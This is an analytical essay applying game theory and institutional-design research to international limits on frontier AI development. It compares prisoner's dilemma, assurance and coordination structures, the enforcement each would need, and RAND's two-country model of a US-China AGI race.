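# The game structure of catastrophic AI risk limits and the enforcement each structure needs

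## The strategic problem and the terms needed to analyse it

A catastrophic AI risk limit is a rule that restrains the development or use of the most capable AI systems to prevent very large or irreversible harm. The states and firms that might accept such a limit face a strategic problem, because what each gains by holding back depends on what its rivals do. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without much reducing the danger. Analysts disagree about the structure of this problem. Some see a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the others choose. Others see an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same, or a coordination problem, where the parties mainly need to agree on a common rule. Analysts also disagree about whether safety depends on the least careful developer or on everyone's combined effort.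 The terms for both disputes come from game theory and the economics of public goods.

### Proposed limits and the parties they would bind

The simplest limit to state is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and until the public strongly backs it. The statement is one sentence long and does not specify what an inspector would look for.

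A cap on training compute gives inspectors something to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a cap. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. The cap is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be prohibited, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. This would rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. But a cap on compute alone would not stop progress, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI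 Research* (2026), because developers can also improve models through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on certain research, though such research is harder to detect than a building full of chips.

A verified pause is a temporary measure. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country would publicly declare its computing infrastructure, and all new training runs would stop for a time. The summary argues against a permanent pause because the pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and because the longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have to succeed.

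Any of these limits would have to bind the United States and China first. A chart by Poleg, a writer on technology and finance, shows the two countries accounting for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in August 2026. The chart is based on a database of notable models from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also places the two far ahead of all other countries. The United States was well ahead of China in May 2025, with about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance to China's 15%, by Epoch AI's count.

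Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate from chip purchases. Epoch AI also found that much of the world's compute lies outside the top frontier laboratories. A limit that bound only companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore miss a great deal of hardware. Further up the supply chain, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

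Even two governments may be too few to sustain a pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would likely hold for a couple of years. Current diplomacy is well short of either pause. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive governance.

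### Payoffs and games

Suppose two states each choose between restraint (keeping within the limit) and racing (developing faster than the limit allows). Each state's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both show restraint, P if both race, and S if it shows restraint while its rival races. The letters abbreviate temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, though P involves no actual punishment. The order in which a state ranks these payoffs determines the game. The numbers in the tables below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

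In a **prisoner's dilemma**, T is above R, R above P, and P above S.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Each is better off if both cut pollution than if neither does, but each would most like the other to do it alone. When such a game has only one round and no central authority, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good", as Barrett (1999) put it.

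In an **assurance game**, R is above T, and P is above S.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A has no wish to cheat a rival that restrains, since 4 beats 3. It will still race if it expects B to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Which one the states reach depends on how confident each is in the other. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is A's better choice when

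*p* > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With the numbers in the table, *p* must exceed one half. If S falls from 1 to −10 because falling behind would be a disaster, the order of the payoffs stays the same, but *p* must exceed 0.92. An assurance game can therefore be very hard to resolve when S is very low, even though neither side wants to cheat.

In a **coordination game**, the parties want to match each other and have to choose among several acceptable rules. For example, two states that both accept a compute cap might each prefer their own method of counting compute.

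| | B uses method 1 | B uses method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses method 1** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses method 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

A prefers the first method and B the second, but each would rather accept the other's method than have two incompatible counts. Once they settle on one, neither gains by departing from it. Barrett's everyday example is the side of the road people drive on. Gibraltar changed sides in 1929 to reduce accidents in traffic to and from Spain, and it didn't need a treaty to force the change.

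Three other orderings come up less often. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, so each wants to race if the other shows restraint and to show restraint if the other races. In harmony, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no agreement to enforce.

### Kinds of public good

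Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good. One country's safety does not use up another's, and nobody can exclude a country that contributed nothing. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules also matter in practice. The amount may instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies this division to global problems and calls the three cases aggregate effort (the sum), weakest link (the smallest) and single best effort (the largest).

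Climate change mitigation is an aggregate-effort good. A tonne of avoided emissions counts the same whichever country avoids it, and Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, remarks that Monaco and Montenegro could choose not to take part without much effect. AI safety would also be an aggregate-effort good if risk rose with the total amount of frontier development, because each developer that slowed down would make everyone a little safer.

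Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the effort fails if the disease survives in even one country. Barrett describes drug resistance similarly, since resistant strains that emerge under poor prescribing in one country can spread to all the others. Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to superintelligence, arguing that if only the cautious stop, somebody else will continue, and a single misaligned system could cause human extinction.

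One contributor is enough to supply a single-best-effort good. Private American money paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. A reliable method of controlling advanced AI might be such a good if its discoverer published it and others could apply it cheaply, though having the method would not by itself make them use it.

The kind of good affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision falls short by considerably less under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and by more under the best-shot rule. Someone who shirks under the weakest-link rule reduces the amount he himself receives, whereas under the best-shot rule everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction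 in the laboratory with players who moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. The finding is encouraging for anyone who thinks AI safety is a weakest-link good, but it does not show that states would comply with a limit.

### Why the kind of good does not settle the game

Barrett uses disease eradication to show that a weakest-link good can produce either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. If a country gains from eliminating a disease at home only once every other country has eliminated it, the game is an assurance game, which Barrett calls a coordination game. If all countries would be better off with the disease gone, but the last one would still find elimination not worth its own cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

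A small model applies the argument to AI. Two states each receive safety worth *b* if both show restraint, but neither receives any if either one races, so safety is a weakest-link good. If only one state races, it earns a private gain *g*, in profit or military advantage, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each earns a smaller gain *h*. The payoffs are therefore R = *b*, T = *g*, P = *h* and S = 0.

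Let *b* be 3 and *h* be 1. If a lone racer's gain, *g*, is 2, the states are in an assurance game, because mutual restraint gives each of them 3 and cheating gives only 2. If *g* is 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Safety depends on the weakest link in both cases, and only the private reward for shirking differs. The dilemma requires *g* to be larger than *h*. If a state gained the same from racing whether or not others raced, the states would be in an assurance game when safety was worth more than that gain and in a deadlock when it was worth less. In AI, *g* is plausibly larger than *h*, since a lead is worth most to a state that holds it alone.

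Aggregate-effort goods are not tied to a single game either. If each state's restraint gives both states a benefit of 2 and subtracts 3 from the restraining state's payoff, then T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −1, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the benefit is 4 instead, the game is harmony, because each state gains more from its own restraint than it loses. An assurance game can arise if the benefit comes only after total effort passes a threshold, or if joining becomes more attractive as others join. Barrett sees the second possibility in technology agreements, where enough early adopters can make adoption worthwhile for everyone else.

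The claim that one reckless developer could endanger everybody is a claim about the public good. Whether Washington or Beijing would cheat on a limit that the other was keeping is a separate question, which depends on how each weighs a lead against the risk that comes with it.

### Monitoring, sanctions and participation

No world government exists to compel a state to accept a limit, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to join and to obey. Enforcement, defined broadly as whatever makes joining and obeying in each party's interest, has three parts.

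Monitoring means finding out whether a party stays within the limit. Barrett recalls that China concealed the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, and that other countries lost the chance to defend themselves. China had no legal duty to report the outbreak, because the health regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

A sanction is any action that others take against a party because it broke the limit or refused to join, from trade restrictions to sabotage or resumed racing. Barrett sets two conditions for a sanction to work. It must be severe enough that cooperating is better than cheating and being punished, and it must be credible, meaning that those who impose it are better off doing so than doing nothing. These conditions conflict because harsher punishments usually hurt the punisher more. Barrett notes that the euro countries' pact on fiscal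 discipline broke down in late 2003, when the threat to punish turned out not to be credible. Credibility is easier to achieve between two parties. In a prisoner's dilemma, each can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other cheats, because a state whose partner cheats does better by racing too. Credibility tends to erode as membership grows, which is one reason it matters whether an AI limit needs two states or all of them.

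Monitoring and sanctions can partly substitute for each other. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *q* and the sanction then lowers its payoff by *c*, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *q* × *c* exceeds T − R. In the prisoner's dilemma table T − R is 1, so *c* must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch a tenth. A sufficient sanction turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each state still fears restraining alone and needs monitoring to be confident that the other is restraining too.

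Participation concerns which states or firms the limit binds, as distinct from whether they comply with it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force without the United States, and Barrett judged that it would fail to reduce atmospheric concentrations materially for that reason. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* summarises work in which Hovi and colleagues distinguish incentives to join with deep commitments, to remain a member and to comply. Joining and remaining both belong to participation here. A treaty can provide one of these incentives without another, and its members can secure wide participation by setting obligations so shallow that no one gives up anything by complying. The question for every model, treaty and experiment on restraint is therefore how much monitoring, how heavy a sanction and how wide a participation its structure requires.

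## What theories of institutional design predict for each structure

Political scientists have argued since the early 1980s that the form of an international institution follows from the problem it solves. On this view, states need inspectors and penalties when they fear cheating, and a forum for bargaining when they disagree only about which rule to adopt. Later work extended the argument from two-player games to treaties with many members, hidden behaviour and an uncertain future.

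### Collaboration, coordination, suasion and assurance

Arthur Stein (1982) distinguished two reasons for states to stop deciding independently. In a dilemma of common interests, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the main example, states have to collaborate. They must agree on what counts as cheating and watch for it, since each still has a reason to cheat after signing. In a dilemma of common aversions, states may disagree about the best outcome but agree on one they want to avoid. They only need to coordinate on a convention, which is then largely self-enforcing.

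Duncan Snidal (1985) objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for all international cooperation. Adding players to a prisoner's dilemma makes cheating harder to deter. In a coordination game, states lose more by leaving a convention as more of them follow it. The difficulty is in initially choosing the convention when states have different preferences.

Lisa Martin (1992) added suasion and assurance problems to Stein's two types of cooperation problem. In a suasion problem, one powerful state would cooperate whatever the others did, and the others take advantage of this. The powerful state can change their behaviour only through threats or rewards, often by linking the matter to another issue. The American government would face a suasion problem if it feared advanced AI enough to stop alone while a rival preferred to continue. In an assurance problem, the institution's main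 job is to give each state enough information to trust the others.

The table below applies these arguments to an AI limit.

| Problem | Why restraint may fail | Monitoring | Sanctions | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration (prisoner's dilemma) | Each state prefers to race whatever its rival does | Extensive, to catch cheating | Heavy enough to remove the gain from cheating | A group small enough to punish credibly |
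| Coordination | States want different rules | Light | Little or none | Wide, since each new member strengthens the rule |
| Suasion | One state restrains and the others exploit it | Aimed at the reluctant states | Threats or rewards from the powerful state | The reluctant states must join |
| Assurance | Each state fears that the other will race | Enough to give confidence in the other's restraint | Little beyond the prospect of resumed racing | Every state whose racing would frighten the rest |

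Which row describes the United States and China depends partly on how bad they expect a catastrophe to be. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state. A state that races alone gains 4, but creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by *L*. If both race, each gains 1 and the chance rises to 15%. A state that restrains itself while its rival races faces the same 10% risk and loses another 2 by falling behind.

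When *L* is 5, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is deadlock. At 20 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, at 50 they are in an assurance game, and at 100 each would restrain even if the other raced. Evidence that the danger is greater than governments thought could therefore replace some enforcement, but only if it convinces both sides. If State A puts *L* at 50 and State B puts it at 20, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too once it knows this.

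### The rational design conjectures

Two-player games leave out a good deal. The simple prisoner's dilemma, for example, has only one way to cooperate, whereas negotiators choose among many possible agreements that favour different states. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) therefore uses four variables, which can occur together in one problem. The first is distribution, which is a problem when states prefer different agreements. The second is enforcement, meaning the strength of each state's incentive to cheat. The third is the number of actors, including how unequal they are. The fourth is uncertainty, which may concern what other states are doing, what they want, or the state of the world, meaning the consequences of anyone's actions.

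These variables are meant to explain five features of an institution: membership (who may join), scope (which issues it covers), centralization (whether a single body handles tasks such as collecting information or settling disputes), control (how members make decisions), and flexibility (how the rules adapt to new circumstances).

Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by how much states must value the future for cooperation to last. Suppose states repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), and each responds to any cheating by racing permanently. A state that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation lasts if each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If the payoff for racing alone rose from 4 to 8, the required fraction would be five-sixths.

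The framework assumes that states care enough about the future to make cooperation generally possible, and it sets aside crises in which immediate incentives outweigh everything else. This assumption is questionable for AI because a breakout, meaning a secret advance beyond the limit to gain a decisive lead, might leave no later rounds in which to punish anyone. Koremenos and colleagues mention a comparable case in arms control. If a first strike could paralyse the opponent, enforcement would be a far greater problem than any disagreement about the level of armaments.

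Their article proposes 16 conjectures, each linking one variable to one design feature, other things being equal. Where the incentive to cheat is strong, they expect states to restrict membership, because enforcement gets harder as groups grow. They cite an argument by George Downs and David Rocke that when one of three states violates a treaty, the other two can punish it only by suspending their own cooperation. The argument applies to any AI limit whose only penalty is resumed racing. If a minor member broke such a limit, the United States and China could punish it only by racing again, which would endanger them too.

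Strong incentives to cheat should also lead states to widen an agreement's scope, so that a state that cheats on one issue loses on another. The American government might resist domestic pressure for tariffs on European wine, for example, because Europe would retaliate against American beef. The same incentives should also increase centralization. A central body can help even if it cannot coerce states. For example, states typically obey the findings of the World Trade Organization's dispute panels, although the organization cannot enforce them.

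When more states take part, a central body is also more useful because it replaces many separate bilateral negotiations. Flexibility is less attractive because renegotiating among many states takes more time and effort. When states cannot see what others are doing, centralized information helps them detect cheating and distinguish it from error. When they doubt what others want, strict entry conditions deter states that intend to cheat. When they cannot foresee the effects of an agreement, they prefer one they can revise.

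The next table applies the conjectures to an AI limit. Its last column gives the results of eight case studies published with the framework, on subjects including European pollution, NATO enlargement and the treatment of prisoners of war. The results come from the project's concluding article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), with qualified support counted as support.

| Feature of the problem | Expected design | What it would mean for an AI limit | Tests in favour |
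|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentive to cheat | Restricted membership | Begin with the United States and China, which can punish each other | 0 of 3 |
| Strong incentive to cheat | Wider scope | Tie the limit to chip supply, trade or shared AI benefits | 1 of 1 |
| Strong incentive to cheat | More centralization | A joint body judges violations and authorises penalties | 3 of 4 |
| Many capable developers | More centralization | One inspectorate replaces bilateral checks | 2 of 2 |
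| Many capable developers | Less flexibility | Members renegotiate the treaty seldom | 1 of 1 |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | More centralization | Shared inspection of data centres and chip stocks | 2 of 3 |
| Uncertainty about preferences | Restricted membership | Costly entry conditions, such as declaring all AI chips before joining | 2 of 2 |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralization | Joint scientific assessment of AI risk | 2 of 3 |
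| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexibility | Regular review of compute thresholds as algorithms improve | 5 of 5 |
| Disagreement over who gains | Wider membership | More states, which creates more ways to balance gains and losses | 3 of 3 |
| Disagreement over who gains | Wider scope | Compensation on other issues for states that give up more | 1 of 2 |
| Disagreement over who gains | More flexibility | Shorter terms, with a chance to renegotiate the shares | 3 of 4 |

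Who controls the institution also matters, although the evidence on this is thin. Koremenos and colleagues expect the states that contribute most to demand the most control, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. An AI limit would depend so heavily on American and Chinese restraint that both governments would probably insist on a veto.

### Where the predictions conflict

Theories of institutional design predict a small group when the incentive to cheat is strong, but a large one when there is disagreement over who gains. The best size also depends on what kind of public good AI safety is. If it is an aggregate-effort good, members lose little by leaving out a minor developer, and a small group that can police itself may be the best available. If it is a weakest-link good, one capable developer outside the group can undo everything the members achieve.

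The case studies suggest that the second consideration often outweighs the first. All three that tested the conjecture about enforcement and restricted membership contradicted it. In one of them, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach studied pollution that flows from one country to another. When German industry dumps chemicals into the Rhine that harm the Dutch downstream, an agreement that leaves Germany out does nothing for the Dutch. An AI agreement that left out a reckless but capable developer would have the same defect. Koremenos and colleagues add that international institutions rarely expel members, so the threat of exclusion seldom disciplines them.

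Koremenos and colleagues recommend a more complex design for such conflicts, with different features for different problems. For an AI limit, a small core of states could keep the power to punish and broaden the agreement's scope to attract other states, for instance by offering access to chips or to the benefits of safe systems. Mitchell and Keilbach found that weak victims of pollution tend to seek agreements that reward the polluter, while strong victims prefer sanctions. A polluter that expects only sanctions from an agreement will try to block it or refuse to join. By the same reasoning, a state that sees little danger in AI would need some inducement to accept a limit, unless the states that wanted the limit were strong enough to coerce it.

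An AI limit also needs some way to change its terms, because better algorithms will loosen any fixed compute threshold over time. But states can stretch an escape clause beyond its purpose, which under an AI limit could give them a legal route to a breakout. Mitchell and Keilbach point out that states prefer rigid rules when each side's benefits depend on the other carrying out the exact terms. Koremenos and colleagues describe one compromise, pairing escape clauses with a central monitoring body. Another is to give a standing body the power to adjust the terms, so that members could update a threshold but no member could decide alone that it no longer applied.

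### Evidence from treaties

Nearly 70% of the findings in the eight case studies strongly supported the conjectures, and about 11% strongly contradicted them. The results were weakest for enforcement, where half of the eight tests went against the framework. Koremenos and colleagues count 13 of the 14 tests that involved uncertainty as supporting the framework. They conclude that many supposed enforcement problems are really problems of uncertainty, because states fear cheating when they cannot see what others are doing. Inspection and open communication can ease that fear, but removing a real incentive to cheat requires a change in the payoffs.

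These studies are too few to settle the matter, and the project deliberately did not test its conjectures against rival theories. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on the design of international law, describes a later and larger test. It used a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders identified the problems behind each agreement and another recorded its provisions. By then the list of possible problems had grown to 12, which can occur alone or together, according to the University of Michigan's project outline, *The Continent of International Law*.

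Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, and about half for settling disputes. Disarmament agreements are the most similar in the sample to an AI limit. An intergovernmental organisation has a formal role in monitoring 63% of them, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Some form of flexibility appears in 96% of the sample.

The larger study also led Koremenos to correct one of the original conjectures. Whether states delegate monitoring to a third party or rely on their own reports depends partly on whether uncertainty about behaviour coincides with an incentive to cheat. Uncertainty alone does not call for a central body. If AI limits are an assurance game, in which neither side wants to cheat, declarations and exchanges of data might be enough. If they are a prisoner's dilemma, both sides want to cheat, so neither can trust the other's declarations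 and outside inspectors become necessary.

Koremenos found that states usually include a punishment provision when cooperation would be unstable without one. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements have formal punishments, but the share is much lower among security agreements. Koremenos (2011) had already asked why states wrote detailed punishments into the International Coffee Agreements but none into the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Her answer is that states sometimes leave punishment out deliberately and handle it informally. If so, an AI treaty with no penalty clause could still rely on an informal threat of punishment. Informal punishment also makes the theory harder to test, because a missing clause may mean either that states needed no punishment or that they had arranged it elsewhere.

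The sample also includes only agreements that entered into force, a limitation Koremenos discusses in an appendix. It omits negotiations that collapsed because nobody could solve the enforcement problem. The data are therefore better evidence of how states design the agreements they manage to reach than of whether a given design would make an AI limit possible.

### Whether deep limits need punishment

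Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) doubted that punishment matters much. They argued that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, and that most violations come from ambiguous terms, limited capacity or the time that domestic change takes. Their approach, known as the managerial school, relies on clear rules, transparency, practical help and continuing discussion among the parties rather than on sanctions. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, agrees that the record of compliance is exemplary. He suggests this is partly because breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation and may make it harder for the state to enter others.

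George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied that good compliance may only show that treaties require little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, and the heavier the punishment must be to deter it. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with deep ones without enforcement.

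The proposed AI limits differ greatly in depth, meaning how much they would change what developers do. A channel for notifying the other side of AI incidents would require almost no change, so compliance with it would reveal little about whether the parties would comply with a cap on training compute. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is much deeper, since companies have already exceeded it.

Koremenos agrees with those who think enforcement is necessary, at least in a prisoner's dilemma. She argues that without a suitable provision for disputes or punishment, states in this situation will not comply and often will not even ratify. In an assurance game, the managerial approach is more plausible because clear rules and transparency address the fear that keeps states racing. Even then, a deeper limit can require a state to have more confidence in its rival, because the state could fall further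 behind if it restrained itself alone.

### Bargaining and enforcement in the same agreement

James Fearon (1998) questioned the practice of assigning each problem to a single game. He argued that most attempts at cooperation share a structure in which states bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. An AI limit would involve both bargaining and enforcement. A cap that froze existing stocks of chips would preserve the American lead in computing power, while a cap that gave each country an equal allowance would require far larger cuts from the United States. Whichever cap the two governments chose, each might be tempted to exceed it.

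Fearon's main result is that a longer future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. The repeated prisoner's dilemma above shows the first effect. The second appears in the coordination game of the previous section, where State A receives 4 a round under its preferred method of counting compute, 3 under B's method, and 1 if they fail to agree. Suppose A can make B give way by holding out for one round. A loses 2 in that round and gains 1 in every round afterwards. If A values each round half as much as the one before, the later gains are worth 1 and holding out leaves A worse off. If it values each round at nine-tenths of the one before, they are worth 9 and holding out leaves it better off. B can make the same calculation, so both may hold out and delay the agreement for a long time.

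Barrett thinks dividing the gains is the easier of the two tasks. If cooperation produces a total gain, side payments can make every country better off than with no agreement, but payments alone cannot make a threat of punishment credible. He criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol for concentrating on targets and timetables and giving too little attention to enforcement and participation. His argument is weaker for AI if the main thing at stake is relative power. Fully compensating one state for losing a military lead might cost the other more than it was willing to pay.

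Lutz-Alexander Busch and Barbara Koremenos offer a partial solution. As Koremenos and colleagues summarise it, their model shows that under certain conditions a series of shorter agreements can keep the future valuable enough to deter cheating while avoiding the difficult bargaining over a single long one. A pause on AI development could follow this pattern by lasting a year or two, with an expectation of renewal. Each government would then have less reason to fight over the initial terms. But each expiry date would also give both sides a reason to prepare to race, and the prospect of renewal would deter cheating only if a state that broke the pause could not win decisively before the next renewal.

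## RAND's two-country model: when a dilemma becomes an assurance game

Whether the United States and China have a strong incentive to cheat on AI limits depends on what each expects to gain and lose by racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, models this choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the advantage of racing exceeds the shared risk it creates, and in an assurance game if the risk is larger.

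### The payoffs

Two countries simultaneously make a one-time choice between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace with less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A*, the value of being first, and the other receives *B*, the value of adopting what its rival developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

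If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which covers catastrophic risks such as losing control of AGI, the use of AGI to create weapons of mass destruction, and conflict between great powers.

The baseline pace corresponds to restraint and the accelerated pace to racing. Even under restraint, AGI still arrives and one country still receives *A*, so the limit is closer to a safety standard that slows development than to a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

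| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| **Country 1 races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Each country has two comparisons to make. If its rival restrains, racing changes its payoff by

T − R = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

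If its rival races, racing changes its payoff by

P − S = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The quantity *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is the improvement in a country's chance of being first multiplied by the difference between first and second place. Racing against a restrained rival is worth *g* − *c*, and racing against a racing rival is worth *g*.

### The boundary between the two games

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Racing then raises a country's chance of being first by 0.2. First place is worth 8 more than second, so *g* is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If *c* is 1, the payoffs are:

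| *c* = 1 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country's payoff is 0.6 higher from racing than from holding back if its rival holds back, and 1.6 higher if its rival races. Both countries therefore race, and each gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back.

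Raising *c* to 2 lowers every payoff except those from mutual restraint.

| *c* = 2 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

Neither country now wants to cheat a restrained rival, because the payoff is 6 for restraint and 5.6 for cheating. Each still prefers to race if the other does, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium, but mutual restraint is now one too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, but in the terms used here it is an assurance game.

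With these payoffs, the formula given earlier for the confidence needed in an assurance game reduces to *g*/*c*. When *c* is 2, each country must think the other at least 80% likely to restrain. The figure is 40% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 16. Restraint therefore becomes possible once the game crosses the boundary, but it still requires high confidence near the boundary and less as the shared risk grows.

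Small differences of opinion about the risk can also change which game the countries think they are playing. If each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe and *c* is the expected loss from racing, then a *c* of 1 means a 1% chance of catastrophe and a *c* of 2 means a 2% chance. The game changes at 1.6%, and nobody can currently estimate the risk that precisely.

But if a country's rival is already racing, *c* does not affect the country's choice, because it bears that cost either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases his reply to RAND on this point. He argues that Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, but that the real race is under way, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given. In his model, a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AGI at an expected loss, and it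 deters no one from deploying.

Tan's argument assumes that nothing will change the rival's decision to race, although a verifiable agreement would be meant to change it. It also assumes that joining a race adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues make this second assumption too, and much of their model depends on it.

### When a second racer adds to the risk

The model treats safety as a weakest-link good. Both countries bear all of *c* if either one races, and the harm is no greater if both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might create more risk than one and that this would change the game, but they do not work out how. The extension below, which is not part of their model, works out that change.

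Suppose each country bears a loss of *c*₁ if one country races and *c*₂ if both do. The gain from racing rather than showing restraint is then *g* − *c*₁ if the rival is restrained and *g* − (*c*₂ − *c*₁) if the rival races. In both cases, a country compares *g* with the risk that its own racing adds. The table keeps *g* at 1.6 and the payoff from mutual restraint at 6.

| Condition | Game | Example | T | R | P | S |
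|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* is above both *c*₁ and *c*₂ − *c*₁ | Prisoner's dilemma | *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 2 | 6.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.4 |
| *g* is between *c*₂ − *c*₁ and a larger *c*₁ | Assurance game | *c*₁ = 2, *c*₂ = 3 | 5.6 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| *g* is between *c*₁ and a larger *c*₂ − *c*₁ | Chicken | *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 3 | 6.6 | 6 | 3 | 3.4 |
| *g* is below both | Harmony | *c*₁ = 2, *c*₂ = 4 | 5.6 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 |

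RAND's model is the case where *c*₂ equals *c*₁, meaning the second racer adds no risk. A country then has no reason to hold back if its rival races, so only the dilemma and the assurance game are possible. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken and harmony as unrealistic for AGI because, when the second racer adds no risk, these games need odd assumptions, such as a country being more likely to finish first if it goes slower. Both games arise from ordinary values once the second racer adds enough risk.

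If risk is strictly additive, each racer adds the same amount, so *c*₂ is twice *c*₁. Then *g* is either above both thresholds or below both, and the assurance game disappears. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* exceeds *c*₁ and harmony if it does not, as in the simple aggregate-effort examples earlier.

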